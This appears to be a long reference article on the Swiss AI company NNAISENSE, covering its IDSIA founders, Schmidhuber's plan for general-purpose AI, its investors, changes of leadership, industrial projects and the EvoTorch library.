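# NNAISENSE: the founding, leadership and business of a Swiss AI company

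## The founders and their plan for general-purpose AI

NNAISENSE (pronounced "nascence") is an artificial intelligence company in Lugano, Switzerland. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Faustino Gomez, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink founded it in 2014. All five came from IDSIA, a public research institute in the same city, and they wanted to build an AI that could learn almost any task. They planned to fund the research through contracts with industrial companies. In October 2025, the Frankfurt asset manager ACATIS announced that it had bought the whole company (ACATIS, 2025). NNAISENSE now has a narrower aim, which is to develop a model of financial markets for ACATIS alone.

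### IDSIA and its methods

IDSIA is the Italian abbreviation for the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Angelo Dalle Molle, who had made a fortune from an artichoke aperitif called Cynar, founded it in 1988. He dreamed of a utopia run on the labour of intelligent machines, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*, a profile of Schmidhuber from May 2018. The institute became public in 2000 and has ties to Lugano's university and the region's university of applied sciences. Schmidhuber, a computer scientist from Munich, became a director there in 1995.

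His group worked mainly on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples or experience instead of following rules a programmer has written. A network consists of many simple units called neurons, as Schmidhuber explains in *One Big Net For Everything* (2018). The neurons pass numbers to one another through connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights until the network does what its builders want. In a recurrent network, some connections loop back, so earlier inputs can influence what the network does later.

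Early recurrent networks were poor at learning connections between events far apart in time. In 1997, Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter addressed this problem with long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that can retain important information over many steps and discard the rest. In the 2010s, Google, Apple, Amazon and others used LSTM in products, mainly for speech recognition and translation. That success probably explains much of the attention NNAISENSE received as a very small company in the Alps.

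Training a network is fairly easy when a teacher can supply the right answers. Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can. The system tries things out, receives a reward when the outcome is good, and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. Several of the founders had worked on a variant called neuroevolution, which Gomez explained in an interview with the trade magazine Today's Motor Vehicles. The programmer starts with a population of networks and scores each one on the task. The best become parents, their offspring combine parts of the parents' code, and the process repeats for many generations. Neuroevolution avoids the computationally demanding calculus of ordinary training, and many computers can share the scoring. But it is very slow for large networks, and the founders had to find a way around that in their plan.

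NNAISENSE wanted to build AI that could learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including ones its makers never prepared it for. This is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the company preferred the phrase "general-purpose AI".

### The five founders

Schmidhuber had wanted to build general-purpose AI since his teens. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that the grandest thing a person could do was to "build something that learns to become smarter than a human". In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said his reason was that whoever builds an AI worthy of the name has in effect solved every other problem too, because the AI can work on those. He took his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in 1991 and had spent almost two decades at IDSIA when he helped start the company.

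Gomez, who became chief executive, was not a former student of Schmidhuber's, although Bloomberg Businessweek described all four of Schmidhuber's co-founders that way. Machine Design's short biography, *Faustino Gomez*, says he took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and then joined IDSIA in Lugano, first as a postdoctoral and later as a senior researcher. His thesis was on neuroevolution for control problems. Part of the company's central idea came from his earlier work in Texas, where he and Risto Miikkulainen published a paper in 1997 on evolving complex behaviour in increments. Schmidhuber cites the paper as one way to teach a network a new task on top of what it already knows.

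Masci was a doctoral student at IDSIA from April 2010 to April 2014, according to The Org's *Jonathan Masci*. He was then a postdoc under Michael Bronstein in Lugano until late 2016, more than two years after the company was founded. There he worked on extending neural networks to graphs and curved surfaces. Koutník had worked with Gomez and Schmidhuber on evolving large neural networks that act on camera images, and the three published on this work with Giuseppe Cuccu in 2013.

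Less is on record about Steunebrink's earlier work. In a January 2017 PR Newswire release, the venture capital firm Alma Mundi Ventures called all four "former IDSIA researchers", which is the safer description. The firm also credited the group with the first recurrent networks to learn, without a teacher, to drive a simulated car by sight, and named Hochreiter as an adviser. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of universal AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, advised the company as well.

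### How contracts were supposed to add up to general ability

Around 2017, the company stated in *NNAISENSE*, a profile on the Swiss job site DataCareer, that its "ultimate goal" was to market general-purpose AIs. It had by then found partners in steel production, finance, mobile devices and autonomous vehicles. It presented its work with them as a way to validate its technology and move from artificial perception towards general AI.

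This variety was deliberate. In *AI Pioneer Wants to Build the Renaissance Machine of the Future* (January 2017), Bloomberg News reported on the plan to train a single AI on one narrow task after another. Each contract would add a skill, the system would reuse what it had learned for earlier customers, and it would learn new tasks faster as its skills accumulated.

Schmidhuber also wanted to keep his former students in Lugano, which he could do even if the plan for general AI failed. Many of the employees had studied under him, and large companies were eager to hire people like them. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that paying them private-sector rates for ambitious projects kept them in the city and away from places such as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which his former protégé Shane Legg had co-founded.

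Schmidhuber published the technical version of the plan in February 2018, in a report that gave IDSIA as his address. It describes a single recurrent network, which he named ONE, and a procedure for teaching it new skills without losing the old ones. Forgetting is a difficulty because training on a new task changes the same weights that store old skills.

1. A new task arrives. The computer makes a copy of ONE and trains the copy on the task by trial and error, for instance by neuroevolution, within a fixed time limit. A second network, with no earlier training, gets the same amount of time. It is there in case the old skills turn out to be a hindrance.
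2. Once a network performs well enough, the computer stores a full record of its successful runs: what came in, and what the network did in response.
3. ONE itself now learns from these records, and from the records of every earlier skill still worth keeping. It has only to imitate recorded behaviour, so the fast, ordinary kind of training will do, and no robot or factory has to run again. Schmidhuber compared this phase to dreaming.
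4. During the same phase ONE learns to predict what its inputs will be at the next moment, and for this even the records of failed attempts are useful. The training also penalises complexity, which pushes ONE to use the same internal parts for skills that resemble each other.
5. The next task begins with the enlarged ONE. Tasks that proved too hard wait for another attempt, and if the system fails at all the tasks that remain, the time limit doubles.

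Slow trial and error thus has to find each skill only once, and ONE then learns it quickly by imitation. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that obeys spoken directions in a maze. Neuroevolution could not learn to recognise speech in any reasonable time. But one copy of the network can easily learn to walk to the north-east corner whatever anyone says to it, and another copy can learn to walk to the north-west corner. In the dreaming phase, ONE then trains on both sets of records together with the spoken commands, and learns which command goes with which walk.

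Schmidhuber uses a measure from algorithmic information theory to explain why a tenth task should be easier than the first. Let p be a program that solves an old problem and q a program that solves a new one. K(q | p) is the length of the shortest program that produces q when p is already available. If the two solutions have much in common, K(q | p) is small, since only the differences need to be specified. A search that tries short, fast programs first will then generally find q much sooner if it can use p. As an example, he imagines a network that has learned to represent videos of people putting toys into boxes. Although a robot arm is nothing like a human arm, the network should already contain some information about such movements, and training it to control the robot may take far less time than starting from scratch.

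### Objections

The mathematics holds only if the shortcut from an old solution to a new one is short and runs fast, and customers' tasks may not meet this condition. Detecting flaws in steel and choosing shares, for example, perhaps share only some low-level pattern-finding. The business plan called for unrelated industries because breadth was the aim, but according to the theory, savings are largest when tasks are closely related. A reasonable hypothesis in the plan's defense is that variety forces a network to form general parts, as with the toys and the robot, but the report contains no experiments that test it.

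Schmidhuber also concedes that in 2018 trial-and-error methods such as neuroevolution were feasible only for networks much smaller than the large commercial ones. A big network can acquire many small skills by imitation, but each skill has to be learned elsewhere first, and trial and error may not find a skill that only a big network could hold.

The procedure also poses a commercial problem that the report does not discuss. It depends on keeping records from all earlier tasks and repeatedly training on them. In contract work, data from a steel mill would continue to shape a network that also serves, say, a carmaker, and many clients would refuse this. Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek about a medical system his team had built for a customer he would not name, and said, "We may never disclose it." Such secrecy does not rule out an undisclosed shared network, but it makes one harder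 to build and much harder for outsiders to verify.

No published result seems to show a single NNAISENSE system accumulating skills across several customers. Evidence of transfer between tasks would not have been difficult to produce, since the 2018 procedure already compares an experienced network with a fresh one on the same task, given the same amount of time. A table showing how often the experienced network won, and by how much, would have been very informative to outsiders. When Gomez described the company's work to Today's Motor Vehicles, the magazine gave "cross-domain knowledge" as the goal, but his examples were separate systems, and he did not suggest that either had learned from the other. One was a controller that parked a model car for Audi, and the other was a network that predicted heat in metal 3D printing for the manufacturer EOS.

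The company's account of itself changed too. By August 2020, *NNAISENSE demonstrates power of AI via new website* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2020) described the founding purpose as neural networks for the inspection, modelling and control of industrial processes. It described the current focus as custom solutions for industrial partners, which is close to the opposite of one system that learns from everybody.

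NNAISENSE returned to the term AGI once, for a product called the Adaptive Rational Core (ARC), a control system meant to reconfigure and manage whole industrial plants without costly stoppages. Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to businesses, reported the launch. NNAISENSE billed ARC as the world's first AGI solution, and Steunebrink, by then the company's director of AGI, presented it as a move away from narrow AI. The announcement includes no test results, customer names or list of tasks that ARC had learned. It also wrongly treats developmental robotics, on which the system is based, as another name for LSTM. An AI that could run any factory would be very useful, but it would fall well short of general-purpose AI as the founders first meant it.

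Despite this, Schmidhuber still believed that size was unimportant. In 2018, when the company had about 25 employees, he told Bloomberg Businessweek that a group that small would be enough to build an AGI and that many of the basic pieces already existed. He had some grounds for confidence, since two people had developed LSTM and NNAISENSE had just beaten 441 other entrants in a contest to make a simulated body run. But these examples show that a few people can have a good idea or solve one well-defined problem, not that they can build an AGI. In a later interview with Jazzyear, he still held the weaker and more plausible view that researchers without much funding could bring about revolutionary changes on the way to AGI.

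The leading general-purpose models of 2026 came from companies that spent billions of dollars. They trained very large networks to predict enormous quantities of text and other data, then refined them with human feedback and reinforcement learning. As in ONE, a single network learns both to predict and to act. But the models' breadth came from the data and computing power used at the outset, not from a sequence of industrial contracts. Schmidhuber has since argued in a talk that all the conceptual pieces of AGI date from the last century, and that they now need to be combined and scaled up with modern computers. Of these tasks, a small team is least equipped for the scaling.

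Schmidhuber's biography on the site of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still described NNAISENSE in 2026 as aiming at "the first practical general purpose AI". In March of that year, he wrote that the company had become less focused on AGI and more specialised in asset management.

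## Investors, revenue and changes of leadership

NNAISENSE was founded in September 2014, according to startup.ch, a directory of Swiss start-ups, and had no venture investor until Alma Mundi Ventures of Madrid invested in January 2017. Until then the company presumably funded itself mainly through contracts. Over the next three years it sold shares to several more investors, mostly large industrial groups or their venture arms.

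### Alma Mundi and the first round

Venture capital firms buy new shares in young companies, hoping to sell them later for far more. Companies raise this money in lettered rounds. Series A is usually the first large round, for a small company that has some customers, and Series B follows to fund expansion. Each round adds new shares, so an existing owner's percentage shrinks unless that owner buys more.

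Alma Mundi reportedly invested between $2 million and $5 million in NNAISENSE. The firm's January 2017 PR Newswire release listed its usual range as $500,000 to $5 million per company. The money was to hire engineers and researchers, since demand was growing in manufacturing and finance. Rajeev Singh-Molares, Alma Mundi's founding partner, pointed to the projects NNAISENSE already had with Audi and ACATIS. ACATIS managed more than €3 billion at the time and was using NNAISENSE's programs for financial prediction.

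Alma Mundi also ran a club of senior executives from hundreds of companies, including Amazon, Bertelsmann, Cisco and Intel. The executives helped it vet start-ups and then introduced the start-ups to possible customers. These introductions may have mattered to NNAISENSE as much as the money, because it wanted contracts in many unrelated industries.

Other investors probably took part in Series A, because NNAISENSE later called Alma Mundi the round's "lead investor". The most likely is the company's adviser Jaan Tallinn. When Series B closed, NNAISENSE announced that his investment company, Metaplanet, had "invested further", so he must have invested before. The business database Owler, in its *Nnaisense Funding History*, has another Series A entry for January 2018, apparently for Alma Mundi again, which could be a second instalment or a duplicate.

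### SCHOTT, Samsung and Series B

In November 2018, the German glassmaker SCHOTT took "a lead role" in NNAISENSE's Series B funding round and received a seat on its board (Printed Electronics Now, 2018). Jens Schulte, SCHOTT's chief financial officer, expected the partnership to raise productivity in SCHOTT's factories.

When the round closed, NNAISENSE named a different lead investor, Samsung Ventures. The Spanish site capital-riesgo.es carried the company's announcement as *NNAISENSE concludes successful Series B investment round*. The other significant investors were SCHOTT and Repsol Energy Ventures, the venture arm of the Spanish energy company. Alma Mundi and Metaplanet added to their holdings.

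The two accounts are compatible, since a round can close in stages. SCHOTT probably led the first stage and Samsung the last. The database entry *NNAISENSE Company* on femtech.health dates the latest funding to 18 December 2019, and Unicorn Nest gives the same date for Repsol's investment. Such databases often copy from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but the company's announcement does not contradict the date.

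Neither SCHOTT nor NNAISENSE announced how much the Series B round raised. Owler lists total funding of $0, but only because it has no amounts on file. SCHOTT's annual reports disclose the size of its stake because German law requires the group to list its shareholdings. SCHOTT owned 5.4% of NNAISENSE on 30 September 2020 (*Annual Report 2019/2020*) and 5.1% on 30 September 2023 (*Annual Report 2022/2023*). The stake was also 5.1% a year later, according to the *Geschäftsbericht 2023/2024*.

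SCHOTT thus received a board seat with only about a twentieth of the shares. If it neither bought nor sold any, the fall in its stake from 5.4% to 5.1% means that the total number of shares grew by about 6%, or between 4% and 8% allowing for rounding. The new shares would have been issued after September 2020, and may have gone to employees with share options or to an investor whom the company did not announce. Calculating the company's value would also require the price SCHOTT paid.

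### When TRUMPF invested

TRUMPF, a German maker of machine tools and industrial lasers, also bought a stake through the venture arm it had set up in 2016. Sources date this investment to either December 2018 or December 2019, but the 2018 date is almost certainly a mistake. It seems to come from startup.ch, which lists the headline *AI startup NNAISENSE attracts German technology group as investor* under 21 December 2018. The article with that headline, on the news site Startupticker.ch, is about SCHOTT.

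December 2019 is a more plausible date for TRUMPF's investment, but the exact date is unknown. NNAISENSE named five investors when Series B closed, and TRUMPF was not among them. femtech.health counts six investors without naming any, so TRUMPF could be the sixth. Dieter Kraft, the managing director of TRUMPF Venture, said in an undated Metrology News interview, *TRUMPF Partners with NNAISENSE Cutting-Edge AI Technology*, that a good fit with the "investor syndicate" was one of his conditions for investing. This suggests that TRUMPF joined other shareholders. It most likely invested during Series B or close to it.

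TRUMPF has not published the sum either. CFI.co's *TRUMPF Putting 'Adventure' in Corporate Venture* (2020) describes a first fund of €40 million that sought minority stakes and typically started with no more than €2 million per company. If NNAISENSE got the usual terms, TRUMPF's first payment was no more than €2 million. TRUMPF's *Our portfolio* page marks another company as sold in December 2021 but has no such note beside NNAISENSE, so TRUMPF presumably still held its stake at that point.

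### What the industrial investors wanted

SCHOTT and TRUMPF were strategic investors, companies that buy a stake partly to get close to a technology. TRUMPF explains in *Venture capital sounds complicated. What exactly does it involve?* that ordinary venture funds put a high return first and accept high risk, while a corporate investor looks for start-ups it wants to work with and offers expertise as well as money.

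In Kraft's account of the NNAISENSE deal, TRUMPF wanted a fully automatic machine for cutting sheet metal but lacked a system that could sort the finished parts into the right boxes. It had found only two companies with the potential to build one, and Kraft judged that only NNAISENSE also had the industrial experience to work out a solution. TRUMPF reached this view by assessing the team directly and talking to NNAISENSE's earlier customers.

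TRUMPF could have hired NNAISENSE without owning any of it, but Kraft also had reasons for buying shares. He wanted an adequate return for the risk, and he saw investment as a good way "to gain deeper insights into a company" and to broaden TRUMPF's own knowledge. TRUMPF, in turn, could give NNAISENSE a working example from its industry to show other customers. Kraft told Jennifer L. Schenker, in *Interview Of The Week*, that a corporate investor should bring knowledge back to its parent company and should not treat start-ups "as a cheaper or faster workbench".

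Kraft had just invested in the company, so his favourable comparison with competitors deserves some caution. But his motives are believable, and they differ from those of a fund like Alma Mundi. A fund profits only if its shares rise in value, whereas TRUMPF could gain from a better machine or from what its engineers learned, even if its shares became worthless. This can make a strategic investor more patient, but it is also a reason to favour its own projects over whatever would make the start-up most valuable. The investor's rivals may also hesitate to give the start-up their production data.

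The investors only partly suited the founders' original plan. They came from glass, machine tools, electronics and energy, which gave the company the variety it had wanted, but none of them needed general-purpose AI to meet its own goals. In the November 2018 announcement of SCHOTT's investment, Schmidhuber still called general-purpose AI the "ultimate goal", while Schulte spoke about production processes. In the company's own statement at the end of the round, general-purpose AI appears only in a list of fields in which IDSIA had made breakthroughs, and the stated aim was now to improve customers' profits.

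The investors may have pushed NNAISENSE away from its first ambition, or the company may have looked for industrial shareholders because it had already decided to concentrate on industry. The order of events fits both explanations. Gomez described the investors as confirmation of a business case that he already considered "extremely strong".

### Staff and revenue

NNAISENSE reportedly had 15 employees in January 2017 and about 25 by May 2018. Later in 2018, Printed Electronics Now described it as having bases in Switzerland and the United States. Later public staff figures are much less precise. The Org, which publishes company organisation charts, and femtech.health both give a range of 11 to 50 employees, which would include both the company's 2017 headcount and twice its 2018 headcount.

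In early 2017 the company reportedly put its 2016 revenue at well under €10 million and expected it to at least double. That description gives only a loose upper limit and would also fit revenue of €1 million. Swiss law does not generally require unlisted companies to publish their accounts, so the later revenue figures in circulation are estimates.

startups.one.gob.es, a Spanish government database of start-ups, estimates revenue at $3.8 million in each year from 2019 to 2021 and $3.0 million in 2022, a fall of 21%. Real sales from a handful of custom contracts would hardly come out the same three years running. The database more likely carried one estimate forward, and the drop in 2022 may be no more reliable than the years before it.

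The estimated revenue of $3.8 million comes to about $150,000 for each of the 25 employees. That had to cover the salaries of sought-after researchers, as well as computers, offices and travel. If these figures are roughly right, contracts left little money for research that no customer had ordered, though the founders had meant them to fund it.

No database entry shows a funding round after December 2019, almost six years before the sale to ACATIS. Either the Series B money lasted a long time, with help from contracts, or the company raised more without announcing it. The extra shares that diluted SCHOTT could have come from a small unannounced investment. NNAISENSE has not disclosed its profits, its losses or the founders' shareholdings, which would settle much of this. ACATIS did not disclose the purchase price, so outsiders cannot tell whether the early investors made money.

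### Who ran the company

Gomez was chief executive from the start. Schmidhuber, the better-known founder, was president in January 2017, when Alma Mundi announced its investment, but by 23 November 2018 he was chief scientist. There seems to be no public explanation for the change. The timing of SCHOTT's investment, at the end of this period, is only weak evidence that SCHOTT asked for it.

In 2021 Schmidhuber became director of the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. He had stopped being president of NNAISENSE about three years earlier, but he continued as its chief scientist after the move. BigMarker (2022), a platform for online events, still listed him under that title for a company presentation on 24 March 2022.

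It is less clear when, or whether, Schmidhuber gave up the title of chief scientist. The European Commission's undated profile *Jürgen Schmidhuber* calls him "a co-founder and former president" of NNAISENSE. When it was written, he was co-chair of KAUST's centre for generative AI and still scientific director of IDSIA. "Former president" refers to the job he had left by 2018, so it does not show when he left any later role. The Org uses the phrase alongside his newer title, describing him as "Co-Founder & Chief Scientist (former President)".

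Gomez and Schmidhuber seem to have divided the work much as their titles suggest. In the SCHOTT announcement, Gomez discussed the board seat and the business expertise it would bring, while Schmidhuber explained the research and its long-term goal. Gomez also spoke for the company when Series B closed and at the sale. Schmidhuber kept his position at IDSIA throughout, so he probably didn't handle much of the daily management, even as president. But he may have had great influence on hiring and research, since many of the staff were his former students.

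The Org's chart lists Masci as chief scientist for deep learning and Rupesh Srivastava, a senior researcher, as director of software infrastructure. It lists Koutník only as a co-founder. Steunebrink, who was director of AGI when the company launched ARC, does not appear. He may have left before the chart was compiled, or the chart may be incomplete. The chart is undated, so it doesn't show when any of the four changed jobs or left.

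By March 2022 the company also had an executive vice president for sales and marketing, Ralf Haller, an engineer who had spent years bringing AI and data start-ups to European conferences. Gomez remained chief executive until at least 2 October 2025, when ACATIS announced the purchase.

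## Work for industry and published research

NNAISENSE sold inspection, modelling and control services to manufacturers. Inspection finds faults in products or equipment from sensor data. In modelling, a network learns to imitate an industrial process so engineers can test changes on the imitation first. In control, a network chooses the settings or movements itself. In June 2023, NNAISENSE's home page connected modelling with control, since a good model of a process lets a network learn to control it in simulation.

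Most of the company's known projects were demonstrations, development work or plans. The best evidence of a system in regular use comes from glassmaking.

### Inspection: steel and wind turbines

The best-documented inspection project is older than the company. Masci, Giusti and colleagues at IDSIA trained a network to find a subtle defect in steel for the manufacturer ArcelorMittal, and described the work in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Image Segmentation with Max-Pooling Convolutional Networks* (2013). They had 534 camera images from a production plant, many badly over- or underexposed. Only 70 showed the defect, and each came with an outline of the defective area. The team trained the network on half the images, used a quarter to tune it and kept the rest for testing.

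The network judged each pixel by looking at a small square around it. Neighbouring squares overlap almost completely, so handling them one at a time repeats most of the arithmetic. Masci's team passed the whole image through the network at once. Max-pooling complicated this, because it keeps only the largest value in each small block and discards values that neighbouring squares need. The team therefore kept a separate output for every possible position of the blocks, or four outputs for two-by-two blocks. On the steel images this was about 1,500 times faster than working square by square, and training took two hours on a quad-core computer.

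The network misclassified 5.8% of pixels in a test sample with equal numbers of defective and sound pixels, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The system flagged an image if it found more than 5,000 defective pixels. It made three mistakes on the test images and also found three real defects that the people labelling the images had missed. The test set had about 134 images, of which perhaps 18 showed the defect, so three mistakes would be a very good result if they were all false alarms but a much weaker one if they were all missed defects.

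The network took 0.07 seconds per image, which Masci and colleagues considered fast enough for routine production. They did not report that ArcelorMittal had installed it. According to Masci's biography on Automation.com, his algorithms for ArcelorMittal were "the first applications of deep learning in heavy industry", which could describe either a trial or a permanent system. The work probably continued in some form at NNAISENSE, since DataCareer listed steel production among the company's fields in about 2017.

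Labelled examples of defects are often scarce, and Masci (2021) compared two ways of dealing with this in *AI-Based Error and Anomaly Detection*. Anomaly detection learns what normal products look like and flags anything else. It needs few or no examples of defects, but it can mistake a change in the background for a fault, and it cannot tell a scratch from a chip. Object detection learns from labelled defects. It handles changing surroundings better and can name the type of damage, but someone must first collect and label the examples.

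NNAISENSE's next known inspection project was outdoors, where changing surroundings are a particular problem. PES (2019) reported that on 2 September 2019 the company announced a partnership with Sulzer Schmid, a Zurich firm whose drones photograph wind turbine blades. The network was to mark suspicious areas in the photographs so that experts no longer had to review the whole blade. Later versions would also sort damage by type and severity. In Sulzer Schmid's announcement, Gomez said he expected to transfer his company's expertise in surface defects from other industries. This comes close to the founders' idea that one contract would help with the next, although engineers could have transferred that expertise without a shared network.

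In August 2020, Controls, Drives & Automation still described the system's capabilities as expected, though it may have gone into use later. Evwind's *Sulzer Schmid completes huge Vestas European blade inspection campaign* describes Sulzer Schmid's experts using "AI enhanced software" to mark damage on Vestas turbines. That software could well have come from the partnership, but the article does not name NNAISENSE as its developer. Neither partner seems to have published an error rate.

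### Modelling: glass and metal printing

The glassmaker SCHOTT, a shareholder in NNAISENSE from 2018, melts glass in large tanks at more than 1,600°C. By August 2020, according to Controls, Drives & Automation, NNAISENSE's networks were evaluating the large amounts of data from sensors in the tanks to help operators keep conditions right.

Masci gave more detail in an undated online talk about speciality glass, hosted by BigMarker. The customer was very likely SCHOTT, though the event page does not name it. NNAISENSE had built a digital twin, a software copy of the production process, from the plant's data. The system used the twin to recommend settings and show which factors mattered most. The agenda described a continuously updated assistance system for operators that was already "deployed on the cloud". Full autonomy was still to come, so people presumably made the final decisions.

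The agenda also advertised "10% increased quality". This could mean fewer rejected pieces or a better score on some internal scale, which might be worth very different amounts of money. A convincing test would compare periods when operators followed the recommendations with similar periods when they did not. Still, this is the only NNAISENSE project in industry with both a reported benefit and a system described as deployed.

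The company's partner in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, was Electro Optical Systems (EOS), a German maker of printing machines. In the process they worked on, a laser fuses metal powder into a solid part, layer by layer. NNAISENSE's network predicted the heat in the part, since uneven heating can distort or weaken the metal. Controls, Drives & Automation credited the model with higher throughput, better quality and less waste, but gave no figures, so it is unclear whether EOS had measured these gains or only expected them.

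### Control: parking, gripping and sorting

In December 2016, at the NIPS machine-learning conference in Barcelona, Audi showed a 1:8 scale model of its Q2 that had learned to park. The car drove on a field three metres square, and its parking space was a metal frame. According to Audi, it used images from two cameras, one facing forward and one back, and readings from ten ultrasonic sensors. An on-board computer turned these into signals for the steering and the electric motor.

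The car learned to park by reinforcement learning. At first it chose its direction at random, then an algorithm identified the successful actions and gradually refined the strategy. Audi did not mention NNAISENSE in its account, but startup.ch lists a video about the project as a collaboration between NNAISENSE and Audi Electronics Venture, an Audi subsidiary. Audi did not report how often the car parked successfully or how many attempts it needed to learn.

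Audi classed the project as "pre-development". Its engineers next planned to transfer the search for a parking space to a real car, according to Autocar Pro's *Audi showcases automatic intelligent parking tech at NIPS, Barcelona*. There seems to be no public evidence that the learned controller reached a car on sale. For object recognition in its new A8, Audi used image processing from another supplier, Mobileye, which had trained its networks on labelled data. This approach is safer for a carmaker because the training finishes before production starts and requires no experiments on the road.

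Less is known about NNAISENSE's work with Festo, a German automation company. According to the title of a video listed on startup.ch, the partners presented "Learning to Manipulate the BionicSoftHand" at Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, in 2019. Festo's BionicSoftHand is a robot hand driven by compressed air. The title suggests a demonstration but doesn't show whether the work led to a product or a factory installation.

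Sorting sheet-metal parts, a problem TRUMPF had not solved, also required a robot that could handle objects well. The parts vary in shape and thickness, and the robot would have to be reliable and keep up with the cutting machine. Kraft, of TRUMPF's venture arm, told Metrology News that solving the task with NNAISENSE was "a potential next step".

Kraft also described uses of AI in maintenance. Software could read technicians' written service reports, recognise which spare part a customer wanted, check the stock and place the order. It could also plan the technicians' routes, and machines could adjust their settings in response to sensor readings and the state of the material. TRUMPF already used AI in many places, but Kraft did not say which of these systems were running or whether NNAISENSE had built any of them. In the longer term, he wanted machines at different customers to learn from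 one another while keeping each customer's data private.

### Learning to Run

NNAISENSE's best-known result in control is its first place among 442 entrants in Learning to Run, a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference (now called NeurIPS). Entrants had to make a simulated human body run as far as possible in ten seconds.

*Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes a body with 18 leg muscles. Every hundredth of a second, the controller received 41 numbers for joint angles, the positions and speeds of body parts, and the next obstacle. It then output 18 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each muscle. The muscles responded with a delay, as real ones do. The obstacles were soft balls fixed to the ground, and the organisers could also weaken a hip muscle that swings the leg forward. The final course had ten balls rather than the three used in training, in positions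 the entrants did not know.

The organisers scored each run with the formula

score = X(T) − λ ∫₀ᵀ √L(t) dt

where X(T) is how far the pelvis had travelled when the run ended at time T, and L(t) is the sum of the squared forces in the ligaments. The second term was meant to discourage movements that would injure a real runner. But the organisers had mistakenly set λ very low, at 10⁻⁷, so distance dominated the score even more than they had intended.

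*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), a joint paper by leading teams, presents eight other methods, all using deep reinforcement learning. Wojciech Jaśkowski and six colleagues, including Koutník and Gomez, published the winning method separately. They used a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The example commands on NNAISENSE's code page switch each muscle either fully on or fully off, which reduces the possible actions at each moment from an infinite number to 2¹⁸, or 262,144. They also treat the left and right sides of the body as mirror images, so what the network learns about one leg helps with the other.

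The settings look like those of proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. This method makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but limits how much the network's behaviour can change in one update. NNAISENSE trained the network in three stages. In the first, the team started several runs, watched the resulting gaits and picked the most promising. The second stage improved that gait using more processors. The third added the ten obstacles and used much smaller learning steps. Training took at least a couple of weeks on a machine with 128 processors, and the team warned that others would find the process hard to reproduce.

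Bloomberg Businessweek gave the winning speed as 4.6 metres per second, or about 46 metres in ten seconds, against 4.2 metres per second for the Chinese team in second place. In NNAISENSE's test of 4,000 runs, one version of the runner averaged 46.0 metres in runs without a fall and 43.5 metres across all runs. It fell in 8.75% of runs. A version the team called "robust" fell in 8.2% and ran about two metres less.

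The prize was a computer worth $70,000, and Koutník told Bloomberg Businessweek, "It was important to show what we could do." The win is good evidence that the team could handle a control problem with many outputs, delayed responses and an unfamiliar course, difficulties that also occur in factories. But the runner could fall thousands of times during training without damaging anything, and the final test used the same simulated physics as the training. For a glass tank, NNAISENSE would first have to learn the simulator from sensor data, and the controller could then exploit any errors in it. A failure in one run out of eleven would be unacceptable in most plants.

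### EvoTorch

In August 2022 NNAISENSE released EvoTorch, a free software library for evolutionary search. Toklu, Atkinson and colleagues (2023), all NNAISENSE researchers, designed it for problems with a very large number of variables. It builds on PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and can divide the work among many processors. Nihat Engin Toklu had also been on the team that won the Learning to Run competition.

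EvoTorch includes genetic algorithms, which combine successful parents as in the founders' earlier neuroevolution. It also offers a method that keeps a central guess, m, and searches around it. One round goes as follows:

1. The program proposes candidate solutions x₁, x₂ and so on by making random changes to m.
2. It scores every candidate on the task.
3. It moves the centre towards the better candidates and away from the worse ones. In simplified form, the new centre is m + η Σ uᵢ(xᵢ − m), where uᵢ is positive for good candidates and negative for poor ones, and η sets the size of the step. The program also adjusts how widely it will search in the next round.

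An example in NNAISENSE's *EvoTorch* applies this method to a standard test function with 100 variables and many low points that are not the lowest. The program proposes and scores 1,000 candidates per round for 2,000 rounds, or two million in all. In another example, each candidate is a complete set of weights for a neural network that controls a simulated humanoid, and the score depends on how well the humanoid moves.

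Timothy Atkinson, one of the developers, explained in VentureBeat's *NNAISENSE announces release of EvoTorch, a rare open source evolutionary algorithm* that ordinary reinforcement learning tries out different actions, whereas evolutionary search tries out whole networks. The search needs only a score for each candidate, not a formula for how a small change would affect that score. This makes it useful for scheduling, product design and robot controllers, all of which Startupticker's *NNAISENSE debuts world's most advanced evolutionary algorithm library* mentions as uses. The drawback is that it needs many trials. Trying two million settings on a real furnace would be impractical, so industrial use again depends on having a fast and accurate model.

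NNAISENSE originally built the library for its own platform. Atkinson hoped outside researchers would build on it and contribute improvements that the company could use in its own projects.

As of November 2026, the latest version of EvoTorch was 0.6.1, released on 14 May 2025 according to pepy.tech's *evotorch*. That was a few months before the sale to ACATIS. After 18 months without a release, EvoTorch no longer appears to be under active development, but people can still install it, and its open licence allows others to continue the work. Pepy.tech counts about 119,000 downloads in total, including automated ones.

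### From general-purpose AI to process control

In November 2018, Schmidhuber still named general-purpose AI as NNAISENSE's goal in Printed Electronics Now's report on SCHOTT's investment in the company. By September 2019, the company profile in Sulzer Schmid's announcement no longer mentioned that goal. NNAISENSE now promised "true AI" for industrial inspection, modelling and process control, delivered as custom solutions.

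By June 2023 the company described its origins in the same terms, writing on its home page that the founders had wanted to take AI "out of the digital world and into the physical". That had been part of their plan, but the company left out the larger part, general-purpose AI. It also told customers there, "There is no off-the-shelf AI". This was a reasonable argument for hiring specialists, but it implied that each new customer would need a good deal of new work. A business like that usually has to hire more people to grow.

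The list of industries also changed. DataCareer's profile from about 2017 named finance as one of the company's fields. A later profile on startup.ch, apparently from 2019 or soon after, listed steel, glass, robotics, additive manufacturing, autonomous vehicles and renewable energy, but not finance.

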